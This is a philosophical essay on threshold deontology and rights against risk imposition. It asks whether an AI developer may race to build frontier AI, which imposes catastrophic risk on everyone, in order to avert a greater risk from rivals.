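# Threshold deontology and the case for imposing AI risk to avert greater risks

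## The racing argument and the right it has to override

Threshold deontology is the view in moral philosophy that it is wrong to treat people in certain ways even when doing so would produce a somewhat better result, but that these prohibitions no longer apply once the harm one could avert is great enough. It bears on artificial intelligence because some AI developers and governments accept that frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, could cause a catastrophe, but defend building it by arguing that a less careful company or a hostile state would otherwise build it first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a version of this defence.

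Building frontier AI quickly in order to stay ahead of somebody else is racing. The party that invokes the argument is the careful developer, and the company or state it fears is the rival. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to a risk of catastrophe without their consent.
2. People have a right that others not expose them to such a risk.
3. If the careful developer holds back, a rival gets there first and the danger is greater.
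4. By taking part, the careful developer lowers the total risk (the chance of catastrophe from all developers together) by enough.
5. It is permissible to infringe a right when that is necessary to avert a much greater harm.
6. So the careful developer may take part.

Premise 2 introduces the right, which seems to help opponents of racing. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter could drop premises 2 and 5 and conclude from the rest that taking part is right if it lowers the total risk at all. But most people do not reason that way about strangers who gamble with their lives, and a defence of racing that ignored the right would persuade few of the people whom racing endangers. If the right is included, slightly improving everyone's prospects is not sufficient to justify racing. Premise 4 therefore includes the word "enough", and how much is enough depends on what sort of right this is and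 how strong it is.

### Terms

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act does not depend only on its results. A deontologist would say that someone who has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday ought to turn up, even if a morning at the food bank would do slightly more good. A constraint is a moral rule against treating people in a certain way, and it holds even when breaking it would bring a somewhat better result. For example, one may not read a colleague's private letters to settle an office quarrel, even if the whole office would be happier for it.

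Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, distinguishes infringing a right, which is acting against it with or without justification, from violating it, which is infringing it without justification. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the example of a man who falls ill and can survive only by taking a little of a medicine that belongs to someone away on holiday. He is permitted to take it, but he still infringes the owner's right. One sign of this is that he owes compensation afterwards, which he would not owe if the right had lapsed. If he took the medicine for a little pleasure, he would violate the right. So even if the racing argument succeeds, the developer may still owe something to the people it has endangered.

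Risk imposition means exposing people to a chance of harm they have not agreed to, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend imposes a risk on anyone who might be coming the other way, including a cyclist who turned off the road a minute earlier and never knew about the danger.

### The puzzle about a right against risk

The familiar right against harm is too narrow to be the right that premise 2 ascribes to people. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a woman who drives home drunk and narrowly misses a pedestrian, who notices nothing. She seems to have wronged him. Yet she did not touch or frighten him, and if he has only a right against harm, she infringed no right of his.

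The right becomes far too broad if it covers every risk. The same woman imposes some risk on pedestrians even when she drives home sober. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that a man who makes toast exposes his neighbour to a chance, perhaps one in billions, of dying in a fire. A right against all risk would seem to rule out all ordinary activity, a difficulty that Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls the problem of paralysis.

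The obvious repair is to say that people have a right only against risks above some cut-off, and that driving sober falls below it. Smith offers two cases against this. In one, someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim with a six-chamber revolver drawn at random from a hundred thousand, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet. The chance of death is one in six hundred thousand, and adding more revolvers can bring it below any cut-off. Yet a bystander could rightly use force to stop the game, a court could rightly punish the player, and no amount of enjoyment would excuse it, all of which usually indicate that a right has been infringed.

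The other case, which Smith takes from McCarthy, concerns a man with a toxic chemical to dump. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each face a one-in-a-million chance, and if those chances are independent, someone will probably be harmed. If the threshold above which a risk infringes a person's rights lies between these two figures, he infringes a right by using the pond but not by using the river. Spreading a danger over more people would then be a way of respecting their rights, which is hard to believe.

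Both difficulties carry over to AI. Consider two projects, one with a 10% chance of killing everyone and one with a one-in-a-million chance. For any one person, the first is somewhat safer than one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. The second is about as dangerous as the risk a Sunday driver imposes on a man who lives by the road, which McCarthy thinks is clearly permissible. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million from the first project and 8,000 from the second. On any plausible cut-off, the first project infringes everyone's right and the second infringes no one's.

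In the river case, the risks to people downstream are independent, so someone will probably be harmed, but it is practically impossible that everyone will be. The AI project with a one-in-a-million risk will almost certainly hurt no one, but if it hurts anyone, it will kill everyone. An account based only on each person's exposure to risk can't capture this difference, because that exposure is the same in both cases.

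### A right that grows stronger with the danger

One way out is to give up the idea that infringing a right is always a grave matter. This builds on Thomson's Tradeoff Idea, according to which one may infringe a claim only if doing so is sufficiently much better for those who gain than respecting it would be for the person who holds it. How much better it must be depends on the claim's stringency, which in turn depends on how badly off the infringement would leave the holder. One may kick a man in the shin and bruise him if that will somehow save four lives, but a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man for organs that would save five, although the net gain is again four lives. So the amount of good needed to override a right varies from right to right, and one cannot judge premise 4 without knowing how stringent the right in premise 2 is.

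Thomson did not extend the scheme to risk herself. Suppose a landowner throws a log onto the highway and nobody trips. It is hard to say whose claim he has infringed. One man walks there every morning, others do so now and then, and another was in Hong Kong that day but might have changed his plans and flown home. The morning walker might have got a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no such thing as *the* harm risked, and therefore no such thing as the size of the risk. Thomson accepts neither a right against all risks nor a right against high ones. She thinks Russian roulette is wrong because it imposes a high risk and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible, an explanation that need not appeal to the victim's rights.

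If Thomson is correct, premise 2 is false as it stands. But she still holds that people have claims against being harmed, and that someone can infringe these without being at fault, as when a man turns on his hall light and, through a freak chain of events, burns his neighbour. A developer whose system killed everyone would have infringed everyone's claim against being harmed, however careful it had been. The 10% project would also be wrong beforehand, for the same reason roulette is, unless the circumstances justified it. The racing argument may get easier to make, though. The demand for a *much* greater good applies to infringing claims, so if people have no claim against the mere risk, it is less clear that the developer needs more than an ordinary good reason to impose it.

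Her log objection also has less force in the extreme case, because "everyone dies" is as definite a harm as a bullet in the head. The objection has more force against real forecasts of AI catastrophe, which cover outcomes from a bad accident to extinction, much as the walker's fall could cause anything from a bruise to a broken neck.

McCarthy takes the step that she declined, and holds that every imposed risk infringes a right, however small the risk. The burden on the person who bears the risk is the harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is therefore as great a burden as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred-unit harm, or the certainty of a one-unit harm. The greater the burden, the greater the good needed to justify the infringement. A pleasant drive in the country is enough to justify a one-in-a-million risk of death, but justifying speeding takes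 something like a badly injured passenger on the way to hospital. Self-defence and similar cases aside, no amount of good normally justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

On this scale, each person's claim against the 10% project is a hundred thousand times as weighty as their claim against the one-in-a-million project. The 10% project seems to belong with the radiation case, and its developer must hope that forestalling a rival is relevantly like self-defence. Each person's claim against the one-in-a-million project is trivial, but McCarthy thinks, provisionally, that small claims add up. If a man may not save on disposal costs by exposing one neighbour to a one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk of death, then he may not save the same money by exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. The developer would expose eight billion people to that risk, and so would need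 a far better reason than saving money. McCarthy admits that how claims add up is an unsolved problem, and a reader who doubts that they do will find the one-in-a-million project about as objectionable as a drive for pleasure.

The standard complaint is that this gives rights too little weight, since making toast would infringe the neighbour's rights and wanting toast would be reason enough to do it. McCarthy suspects that the complaint is left over from the belief that rights are absolute. He adds that people already take risks too lightly, including very small risks to very many people. That reply is better than it first looks, and AI may be the best illustration of it.

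McCarthy's treatment of Russian roulette is less convincing. A Sunday drive and a game of roulette with a million-chamber revolver impose the same risk and might give the same pleasure, yet only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests that the player intends the risk while the driver merely foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. A third party offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour, and he agrees. He only wants toast and has no wish to endanger anybody, but Smith thinks his conduct is hardly better than that of someone who plays for the thrill. This seems right, and it also applies to AI developers. No AI company wants to put the world in danger, but if Smith is right, that does little to justify the danger.

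### Is the risk itself a harm?

Another approach is to keep the simple right against harm and argue that the drunk driver did harm the pedestrian after all. John Oberdiek gives the most developed version in *Imposing Risk* (2017). Suppose somebody lays a trap on a path. Even if no one treads on it, the people who might have used the path have lost a safe option. People need a sufficient range of acceptable options to lead lives of their own, and whoever imposes a risk on them takes some of those options away. That loss is a harm, though not a material one. Claire Finkelstein (2003) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks and a preference against them, so a risk leaves them worse off even if nothing comes of it. Adriana Placani (2017) reaches it by arguing that a wrongful risk sets back a person's interest in being treated with dignity.

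Rowe rejects all three. In one case, a would-be killer aims a revolver at a man on a park bench, reasonably believing that it holds one bullet and five empty chambers, but the "bullet" is a blank. The one-in-six chance of a death exists only in the killer's mind, so it cannot close off the man's options as a trap does. A risk may have to exist outside anyone's mind to harm him, so in a second case a machine tumbles twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at the man if number 13 comes up. The risk could harm him only during the tumbling, because there is no risk before the machine starts and only a result once a ball has come out. But if a perfect predictor could tell that number 13 will not come up, someone looking after the man's interests who knew the prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Aiming what one takes to be a loaded gun at a man affronts his dignity whether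 or not there is any real chance of his being shot, so the affront does not show that the chance harms him.

The predictor is the weakest part of the example. The example requires real chances to exist even though a perfect predictor already knows the outcome, an assumption Rowe openly makes and attributes to his opponents as well. If the draw is truly undetermined, there is no outcome for the predictor to know in advance, and the guardian has every reason to pay.

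Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, reaches a similar conclusion without a predictor. People want not to be at risk because they want not to be hurt. Frustrating a desire that derives from another in this way does not by itself make a life go worse, just as fresh snow does not improve the life of a man who wanted it in order to ski but then stayed at home. Against Oberdiek, Bowen argues that a baby or someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease does not lead an autonomous life, and so has no range of choices to lose, yet playing roulette on either is still plainly a serious matter. I think this objection is decisive against the view that lost options fully explain what is wrong with imposing risk, and it matters for premise 2, which covers everyone.

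On Oberdiek's account, the 10% project clearly deprives the rest of humanity of an acceptable range of options. A trap on one path leaves other paths open, whereas a chance of universal death attaches to every option anyone has. The account offers little guidance when the chance is one in a million. People already live with risks of that size, and it would be odd to say that they no longer have an acceptable range of options.

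If risk is not a harm, the right in premise 2 needs some other basis, and its strength becomes hard to measure. Bowen notes that on many theories of rights, other things being equal, a right's stringency depends on how much harm its holder would suffer if others violated it. In a case of pure risk, where the danger passes and nobody notices, there is no such harm. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, suggests instead that risking someone's death is wrong because killing is wrong, even when nobody dies. In support, she observes that the worse an act is, the worse it is to risk committing it. This view seems natural in the case of AI. People object to a project that might kill them because it might kill them, and a theory that appeals to some subtler injury probably misidentifies their objection. However, Maheshwari's view leaves open how quickly the objection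 should weaken as the probability of death falls.

### Probability and normalcy

Smith thinks probability is the wrong thing to consider, or at least not the only thing. With the hundred thousand revolvers, the bullet has to be somewhere, and it would be no stranger for it to be under the hammer than anywhere else. Nobody would ask how the victim's death could have happened, but if a man made toast and his neighbour died as a result, everybody would ask whether the wiring was faulty or why he did not put the fire out. In this sense, an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it calls for special explanation by factors beyond the act itself, regardless of how often it occurs. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers, for example, is very improbable but still normal.

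We can therefore measure risk in two ways. Probabilistic risk is the familiar kind, while normic risk is higher the less abnormal the bad outcome would be. More exactly, suppose we rank all the ways things could go by abnormality, with the most normal at rank zero. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the number of ranks between the most normal situations in which someone performs the act and the most normal ones in which the act also does the harm. For roulette the difference is zero however many revolvers there are, so the normic risk is as high as it can be. For toast the difference is large. Smith proposes that people have a right against high normic risk. Low-risk roulette infringes this right but toast does not, a result that neither a right against all risk nor a probability cut-off could give. Spreading a high normic risk across a group also can't make it low for everyone,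 because if it would be fairly normal for someone in the group to come to harm, there must be a particular member for whom it would be fairly normal.

Smith's only explanation of why normalcy should matter so much to what people owe each other is a tentative one about responsibility. If making toast leads to a death, part of the blame falls on faulty wiring or a gas leak, whereas someone who causes a death by playing Russian roulette bears all of it.

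On this view, whether an AI project infringes anyone's right depends on whether a disaster would need explaining, and the probability of disaster alone doesn't settle it. If developers train a system by a process that might give it any of many goals, a few of them lethal, and can't tell which it has, a catastrophe would be one of the normal results, like the bullet under the hammer. Even the one-in-a-million project would then infringe the right of every person alive. But a project resembles the toaster, and infringes nobody's right, if disaster could come only from several working safeguards failing together, each for a separate reason.

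The problem is that the second verdict also holds at 10%. Smith accepts a similar consequence in a revised version of the river case, where fences and trespass laws keep people away from the water. Any injury would therefore call for special explanation, but so many people live downstream that somebody will more likely than not get through and be hurt. On the normic view alone, the man who dumps his chemical there infringes no one's right. Few people who live near such a river would agree, and it is much harder to dismiss a one-in-ten chance of extinction on the ground that extinction would call for special explanation.

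Smith mentions, without developing it, the option of holding both views, so that a high risk of either kind infringes the right. That combination handles the two projects best. The 10% project infringes everyone's right however the danger arises. The one-in-a-million project does so only if catastrophe would be a normal result of it, which depends largely on how one describes the act. "Training a system nobody fully understands" and "training a system behind five layers of monitoring" may both describe the same work, and Smith concedes that a complete theory would need a principled way to choose between such descriptions. A developer will prefer the second, but to justify it the developer has to show that the safeguards work well enough for their failure to be a surprise, which a low estimate of the odds does not show.

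## Threshold deontology: when the stakes override a right

If the 10% project infringes everyone's right, its developer must rely on premise 5, which allows people to infringe a right to avert a much greater harm. Philosophers have mostly tested this principle on cases of killing and torture, where the numbers are easy to vary.

### One case, three answers

*Deontological Ethics*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, discusses a case in which terrorists have hidden a nuclear device and N people will die unless an official tortures one innocent person. Moore defends threshold deontology, while Alexander attacks it.

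A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would torture one person to save two and would think it wrong not to. An absolutist would refuse even to save a million. Kant wrote that it would be better for the whole people to perish than for injustice to be done. A threshold deontologist would refuse to do it to save two people but would do it to save enough people, whether that means fifty, a thousand or a million.

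In *Deontology*, Rawling describes the difference in terms of the strength of the reason not to kill an innocent person. For the absolutist, this reason is infinitely strong, so nothing can outweigh it. For the threshold deontologist, it is finite but stronger than the badness of one death alone would make it. For a simple consequentialist, it is exactly as strong as the death is bad.

Consequentialists and threshold deontologists will agree in many cases, because a consequentialist may count a killing as a terrible result. Rawling separates them with a case in which killing an innocent person to quell a riot is the only way to stop many other people from doing the same. A consequentialist who hates such killings should commit one, because doing so reduces their number. A deontologist who recognises a constraint against such killings refuses, at least until the number of other killings is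 very large. Racing has a similar structure, since the careful developer endangers people to stop somebody else from endangering them more.

Absolutism is hard to believe when N is large. McMahan (2008), who opposes torture, holds in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* that the case against it cannot plausibly be absolutist. An absolute ban on imposing risk would also run into the problem of paralysis, so the absolutist would have to restrict it to grave risks and say where those begin. McMahan makes a parallel point about torture in a newspaper essay quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site. The absolutist must pick some degree of suffering and hold that not even preventing a billion murders could justify inflicting that much. So absolutists also need a threshold, but they apply it to the severity of the risk or suffering imposed rather than to the amount of harm averted.

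An absolutist can also deny that a million deaths are a million times worse than one. John Taurek argued in 1977 that each person suffers only his own harm, so nobody suffers the sum. Alexander and Moore point out, as a drawback, that if deaths do not add up, the number of people on each track gives no reason to turn a runaway trolley from five people towards one, or to refrain from turning it from one towards five. For AI, Taurek's view would weaken the developer's reason to forestall a rival, but it would also remove most of what makes extinction worse than a single death.

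Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) made constraints central to political philosophy, left open whether one may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He raises the question in a footnote and says he hopes largely to avoid it. Moore (1989) took it up in *Torture and the Balance of Evils*, while writing about an Israeli commission's report on the interrogation of terrorist suspects. He compares a constraint to a dam, an analogy he owes to Joseph Raz. Water can rise a long way behind a dam without any effect, but it spills over once it reaches the top.

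Moore set his threshold very high. He thought that almost no decision a real interrogator faces, and perhaps none, would reach it, so in practice his view would forbid torturing the innocent as firmly as absolutism does. Thomas Nagel, by contrast, gives fifty lives as an example of a threshold for murder. Moore's reassurance depends on the usual stakes of an interrogation. A developer who speaks of human extinction claims to face stakes far above either threshold, so an exception that would hardly ever apply to an interrogator could routinely apply to the developer.

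### Fixed and relative thresholds

Threshold deontologists disagree about whether the threshold for overriding a right depends on what one does to the victim. Let H be the harm averted and h the harm imposed on the people whose rights one infringes.

- Fixed threshold: one may infringe the right if H ≥ T.
- Relative threshold: one may infringe the right if H ≥ k × h, where k is greater than 1.

Suppose the fixed threshold T is a thousand lives and the relative threshold k is a thousand times the harm done. Killing one person to save a thousand passes both tests. Killing 500 people to save a thousand passes only the fixed test, and breaking one man's finger to save 900 people passes only the relative one. The last two results count against the fixed form.

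Alexander and Moore call the fixed form "simple" and contrast it with a "sliding scale", on which more serious wrongs have higher thresholds, so stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. Harm is not the only thing that makes an act wrong, so a fuller version of the relative threshold would have a different k for each kind of right, with a higher k for torture than for deceit. Thomson's Tradeoff Idea is a view of this kind. For any right, k = 1 means that any net benefit is enough, as a consequentialist would say, and as k grows without limit the view becomes absolutism.

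It is also unclear how one should reason after crossing a fixed threshold. On the usual description, consequentialism then applies, so one may kill 999 people to save a thousand. Alexander and Moore mention the alternative of continuing to give extra weight to what one does oneself, but that would bring back something like k.

### Why there and not somewhere else?

Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, objects that no threshold deontologist can say why the threshold lies where it does. Ellis (1992) had already developed this objection in detail in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. In Ellis's example, hijackers threaten to blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless someone commits a murder. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and, Ellis supposes, that Act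 400 is not. So the acts must change from wrong to right somewhere in the series. But nobody can give a reason for putting the change at Act 27 rather than Act 28, and the difference between right and wrong surely can't be arbitrary.

Some philosophers answer that a wise person would judge each case on its merits. Ellis considers this a bluff, because judgement needs a basis, and nobody has explained how to weigh the wrongness of a murder against the badness of many deaths. Others answer that there is a reason for the exact cut-off, but nobody knows what it is. Ellis compares this to the belief that a foetus becomes a person at a precise moment that no one can detect. He thinks that belief is false but sensible, because there might be more to learn about what a person is. But there seems to be nothing more to learn about the deaths of 27 people that would explain why the cut-off falls there.

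He thinks the trouble arises because a constraint and a concern for consequences are different kinds of consideration. The wrongness of murder does not come from its results, so there is no common scale for weighing the two. Speed limits, by contrast, exist to prevent deaths and injuries. When someone breaks one to get a man with a heart attack to hospital, people may disagree about whether that was reasonable, but they know what to consider.

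Ellis reports that the most popular reply is to deny that there is an exact number. One version appeals to vagueness. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, yet some men are bald and others are not. Similarly, Act 1 may be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly permissible, with no sharp line between them. This answers the demand for a number well, but it does not explain why the blurred region should lie in the tens rather than the millions. That part of the objection is the one that matters for AI, since two people who both believe in thresholds could differ a thousandfold about where to put them.

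Cook (2017) replaces the single threshold with a range in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* ("moderate deontology" is another name for threshold deontology). In his illustration, murder is wrong before Act 50, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and obligatory after that. The range covers the cases where ordinary people's intuitions become uncertain, and Cook would locate it by averaging their considered judgements within each culture. He thinks this is not arbitrary, because threshold deontologists aim only to organize common sense.

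A survey would show where people place the threshold but not whether they are right. Alexander writes that even if almost everyone agreed on a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation. Cook replies that a theory of common sense does not need one. Even if he is right, his method fails for AI, because the risk falls on every culture at once. A developer can hardly use its own country's low threshold to justify endangering people in a country where the threshold is high, and Cook offers no way to average the two thresholds.

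Moore gives a more promising reply in a later paper, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), published in Heidi Hurd's collection *Moral Puzzles and Legal Perplexities*. Alexander suspects that deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples. Moore answers that the duty not to torture defeats the duty to save two people because it is more stringent. If stringency settles that case, it can also settle cases where more lives are at stake. The threshold is just the point at which the duty to save people becomes the more stringent one, as it may when a million lives are at stake.

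Promises have thresholds. A woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may not break her promise to finish a crossword, but she may break it to take an injured child to hospital. She can't say exactly how badly hurt the child has to be, but nobody concludes from this that promises are arbitrary. Moore accepts that deontologists still need to define stringency without simply restating their verdicts. He therefore explains how constraints can have thresholds, but not where any particular threshold lies.

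Ellis's objection has less force against a relative threshold when the harms on both sides are of the same kind. A developer that imposes one risk of extinction to avert another can compare the two, much as one compares dangers on the road. But there is no scale for measuring k, the extra weight given to the fact that the developer itself would be endangering people who have not agreed to it.

### Endangering one more person

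Alexander's other objections assume that the threshold is known. Suppose that police may torture an innocent person if at least a hundred lives depend on it. A terrorist has hidden a bomb and 99 hostages, so the police may not torture his innocent mother. They lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb, which brings the number to a hundred, then torture the mother, learn where the bomb is and save everybody. The man may even end up better off, since the explosion might have injured him where he was before. It seems absurd that the police could gain permission to torture one innocent person by endangering another.

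Cook replies that the luring breaks a constraint of its own, because the police use the man as a means to the torture. A hundred lives are just enough to justify the torture, so they can't also justify the luring, although a million lives might justify both. This answers Alexander's version of the case. But if the hundredth person strays into the area by accident, the police have broken no other constraint, and whether they may torture the mother still depends on whether a stranger happened to be there.

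A vague threshold helps, because one more hostage would not turn a clear wrong into a clear right, though fifty more might. A relative threshold does not remove the problem either, since each additional person in danger adds to the harm averted. A developer could do something similar by alarming its rival into greater haste and then citing the greater danger, but lesser-evil justifications have a separate condition on whether people may rely on an emergency they helped to create.

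In another of Alexander's cases, the terrorist has a hundred hostages in different places. The police begin to torture his mother, and he tells them where to find one hostage, which leaves only 99 in danger. If the police have to stop, they have tortured her to save a single person, which the threshold was meant to prevent. Cook says that they should go on, because the torture as a whole will save a hundred people. He also accepts that if the terrorist revealed where only fifty of the hostages were, the torture would never have been permissible. This is consistent, but the police could not have known when they began how many hostages he would reveal, and someone who has to decide beforehand needs a rule that does not depend on how things turn out.

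Alexander's third case deserves more attention from people interested in AI. The police have captured the terrorist's innocent brother and sister. Unsure whether torturing one will be enough, they torture both and save a hundred hostages. Alexander assumes that the police may torture one person, but not two, to save a hundred. Whose right did they violate? Cook answers that if torturing one would have been enough, the police committed a single impersonal moral wrong, which does not attach to either sibling. This is a serious drawback, because part of the appeal of rights is that whoever violates them wrongs somebody in particular, who can complain about it.

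A relative threshold offers a better answer. If torturing one person requires a hundred lives at stake, torturing two requires two hundred. With only a hundred at stake, the police had no justification for a plan to torture both siblings, so they violated the rights of both. If the threshold were fixed and consequentialism applied above it, the same hundred lives would have been enough to justify torturing both. Alexander's assumption that they are not enough suggests that thresholds rise with the number of victims. An AI developer infringes the rights of billions of people, so it matters a great deal whether the threshold rises with each of them.

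### Does the right still count above the threshold?

Alexander complains that, under threshold deontology, people suddenly become resources for others when the number of lives at stake reaches N. The complaint is fair if consequentialism fully replaces deontology at that point, because the victim's right would then make no difference to what anyone may do to her.

Cook holds that breaking a constraint always remains wrong to some extent, even when it is the right thing to do overall. Someone who tortured one innocent person to save a whole city from torture would have acted rightly, but should still apologise to the victim or make amends. In Thomson's terms, he would have infringed the victim's right without violating it. A developer whose system killed everyone could not make amends to anyone, so it has to provide whatever it owes people for the risk while they are still alive.

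Even after a right has been overridden, it can also limit what one may do next. Suppose an official has permissibly tortured one person to save a million, and could now save two more people by torturing somebody else. If the constraint has lapsed, saving two lives is reason enough. If it still has its full weight, the second torture needs its own justification, and saving two lives is not enough. A developer with good grounds for taking part in the race might likewise want to skip a month of safety tests. If the constraint has lapsed, the developer need only show that the benefits slightly exceed the added danger. On a relative threshold, which applies to each further risk as well as to the project as a whole, the benefits must exceed k times the added danger. Without that requirement, a good reason to join the race would also excuse any number of shortcuts whose benefits were only slightly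 greater than their dangers.

In *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, Smilansky (2003) argues that threshold deontology is not deontology at all. Suppose that terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent man. Punishing him might be the right decision, but Smilansky thinks nobody could make it as a deontologist, because a deontologist must oppose such a clear injustice. He argues that someone who sometimes puts constraints first and sometimes consequences is a pluralist, and that calling this person a deontologist hides how mixed ordinary moral thinking is.

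Cook answers that the mixture is far from even. By Nagel's figure, a constraint against murder carries about fifty times the weight of a concern for consequences. One must also examine the constraint first to learn how bad the consequences have to be, and in everyday life the constraint usually settles the matter before anyone thinks about consequences. Cook thinks these points, together with the wrongness that remains above the threshold, justify the name, but concedes that they would not do so for a view with low thresholds.

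Much of this dispute is about a word, but Cook's concession is useful. A company that claims to respect people's rights but would endanger everyone to reduce the total risk slightly gives those rights almost no weight of their own, so its argument, though it may be a good one, is consequentialist.

Amartya Sen raised a related worry, that any system of thresholds must ultimately rest on comparing consequences, including the badness of breaking the constraint. Alexander and Moore allow that a sliding scale may permit exactly the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does. Moore answers, in a note to his 1989 article, that a threshold deontologist does not regard his own wrongdoing as just another bad result to weigh against similar wrongs he could prevent. The fact that he would be the one to do it counts separately. For the careful developer, this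 means that the greater risk a rival would impose is relevant, but that preventing it does not offset an equal amount of risk the developer imposes.

### When catastrophe lies on both sides

The standard examples weigh a catastrophe against a limited wrong, as when a city will burn unless an official tortures one person. Defenders of racing also cite a catastrophe, the one that a rival might cause. But to avert it, the careful developer imposes on people a chance of the same catastrophe.

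A fixed threshold is a poor guide here. Suppose a plague will kill a million people, and a virologist can stop it only by releasing a second virus, which will kill 900,000 people elsewhere. If the threshold is a thousand lives, the harm averted is far above it, so the constraint lapses. Only the net saving of 100,000 lives then matters, and the virologist may go ahead. A consequentialist would say the same, so the rights of the 900,000 have made no difference. With a relative threshold and k = 10, the virologist may release the virus only if it would kill 100,000 people or fewer.

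This also gives "enough" in premise 4 an exact meaning. If the developer imposes a risk *a* and averts a risk *r*, taking part lowers the total risk by *r* − *a*. A relative threshold requires *r* to be at least *k* × *a*, so the total risk must fall by at least (*k* − 1) × *a*. If *k* is 10, the developer must lower the total risk by at least nine times the risk it imposes.

Another problem with a fixed threshold is that both sides can invoke it. If each of two companies would remove the danger from the other by winning the race, and both dangers are above T, both companies may race. A relative threshold can justify at most one of them on any given set of facts. To justify both, the danger from the first company would have to be at least k times the danger from the second, and vice versa, which is impossible when k is greater than 1. Each company may still sincerely believe that it is the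 justified one.

Defenders of racing have a serious objection to this. If k is always 10, nobody may kill two billion people even to save the other six billion from certain death, because the harm averted is only three times the harm imposed. Many people would call that fanatical, and philosophers introduced thresholds to avoid fanaticism. A threshold deontologist could answer by letting k fall as the harm averted grows, so that it might be 50 for a murder that saves a few dozen people and only 2 or 3 when humanity's survival is at stake. That would make racing much easier to justify, but a slight reduction in the total risk would still not be enough unless k fell to 1. The right would then have no weight in the one case where every living person holds it.

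## Thresholds when every outcome is a matter of probability

The virologist with the second virus knew how many people each virus would kill. A developer deciding whether to race does not know how many people its own system or its rival's would kill, and either system may harm nobody. A constraint against killing innocent people is clear when someone knows that an act will kill, but it leaves open what they should do when an act might kill.

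Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways an absolutist could treat acts that might break a constraint. The first forbids any act that has any chance of breaking it, which brings back the problem of paralysis. The second forbids only acts that are certain to break it, and since almost nothing is certain, the constraint would almost never apply. The third sets a cut-off probability *t*, above which nothing can justify the act and below which good enough consequences can. Criminal courts seem to need something like this, because a court that demanded certainty of guilt would never convict anybody. Threshold deontologists need an answer too, because someone who would not kill one person to save two still has to decide whether to take a 1% chance of killing him to save two.

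### Permissible singly, forbidden together

Jackson and Michael Smith (not the Smith who measures risk by normalcy) raised a famous difficulty for cut-offs in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents their case, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He may shoot a skier who means to kill, but he must never shoot one who is oblivious, and he can't tell which kind either skier is. Each skier independently has the same probability *p* of being innocent.

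The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*². Suppose the cut-off is 5% and *p* is 4%. The risk from each shot is below the cut-off, but the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is 7.84%, which is above it. So the marksman may shoot either skier but not both. Judging each shot separately would allow him to shoot both. But if he could hit both skiers with one bullet, that single shot would carry a 7.84% risk and be forbidden. It is hard to believe that whether he may kill both skiers depends on how many bullets he uses.

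Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, answer that the cut-off applies to each person separately. Neither skier has more than a 4% chance of being wronged, so the marksman may shoot both, however many bullets he uses. Huemer, and later Jackson and Smith, pointed out that this fails when someone endangers the same person several times. AI is such a case, because every new system endangers the same eight billion people. If the catastrophe is extinction, each person's risk is also the same as the total risk, so applying the cut-off to each person separately makes no difference.

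In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends judging each choice separately, even when a single bullet carries out two choices. He admits the odd result that whether the marksman may fire the single bullet depends on whether he could have used two bullets instead. If the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, he has just one choice, and the cut-off forbids it.

Tarsney also shows how hard it is for an absolutist to stop risks from adding up. Suppose a woman may take a 1% chance of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people in different places may each do the same. If they may, it seems that she may do it a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing one button, which would give her about a 99.996% chance of killing somebody. One could resist the step from a thousand people to one person by giving everyone a lifetime "moral risk budget",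 but then she might have to refuse a risk that a stranger could take, merely because she had already taken others. Tarsney finds this implausible. It is less implausible for a company that keeps endangering the same people, because they have good reason to care how often it has already done so.

### Ignoring small risks, or weighing them

Another way to apply a constraint under uncertainty is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives several reasons not to. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore possibilities less likely than 0.3%. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101, and each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit. Boris must cancel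 his test, but Doris may go ahead because each of her two risks falls below the cutoff. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dividing catastrophe into engineered plagues, cyberattacks, loss of control and so on, and finding each one too unlikely to consider.

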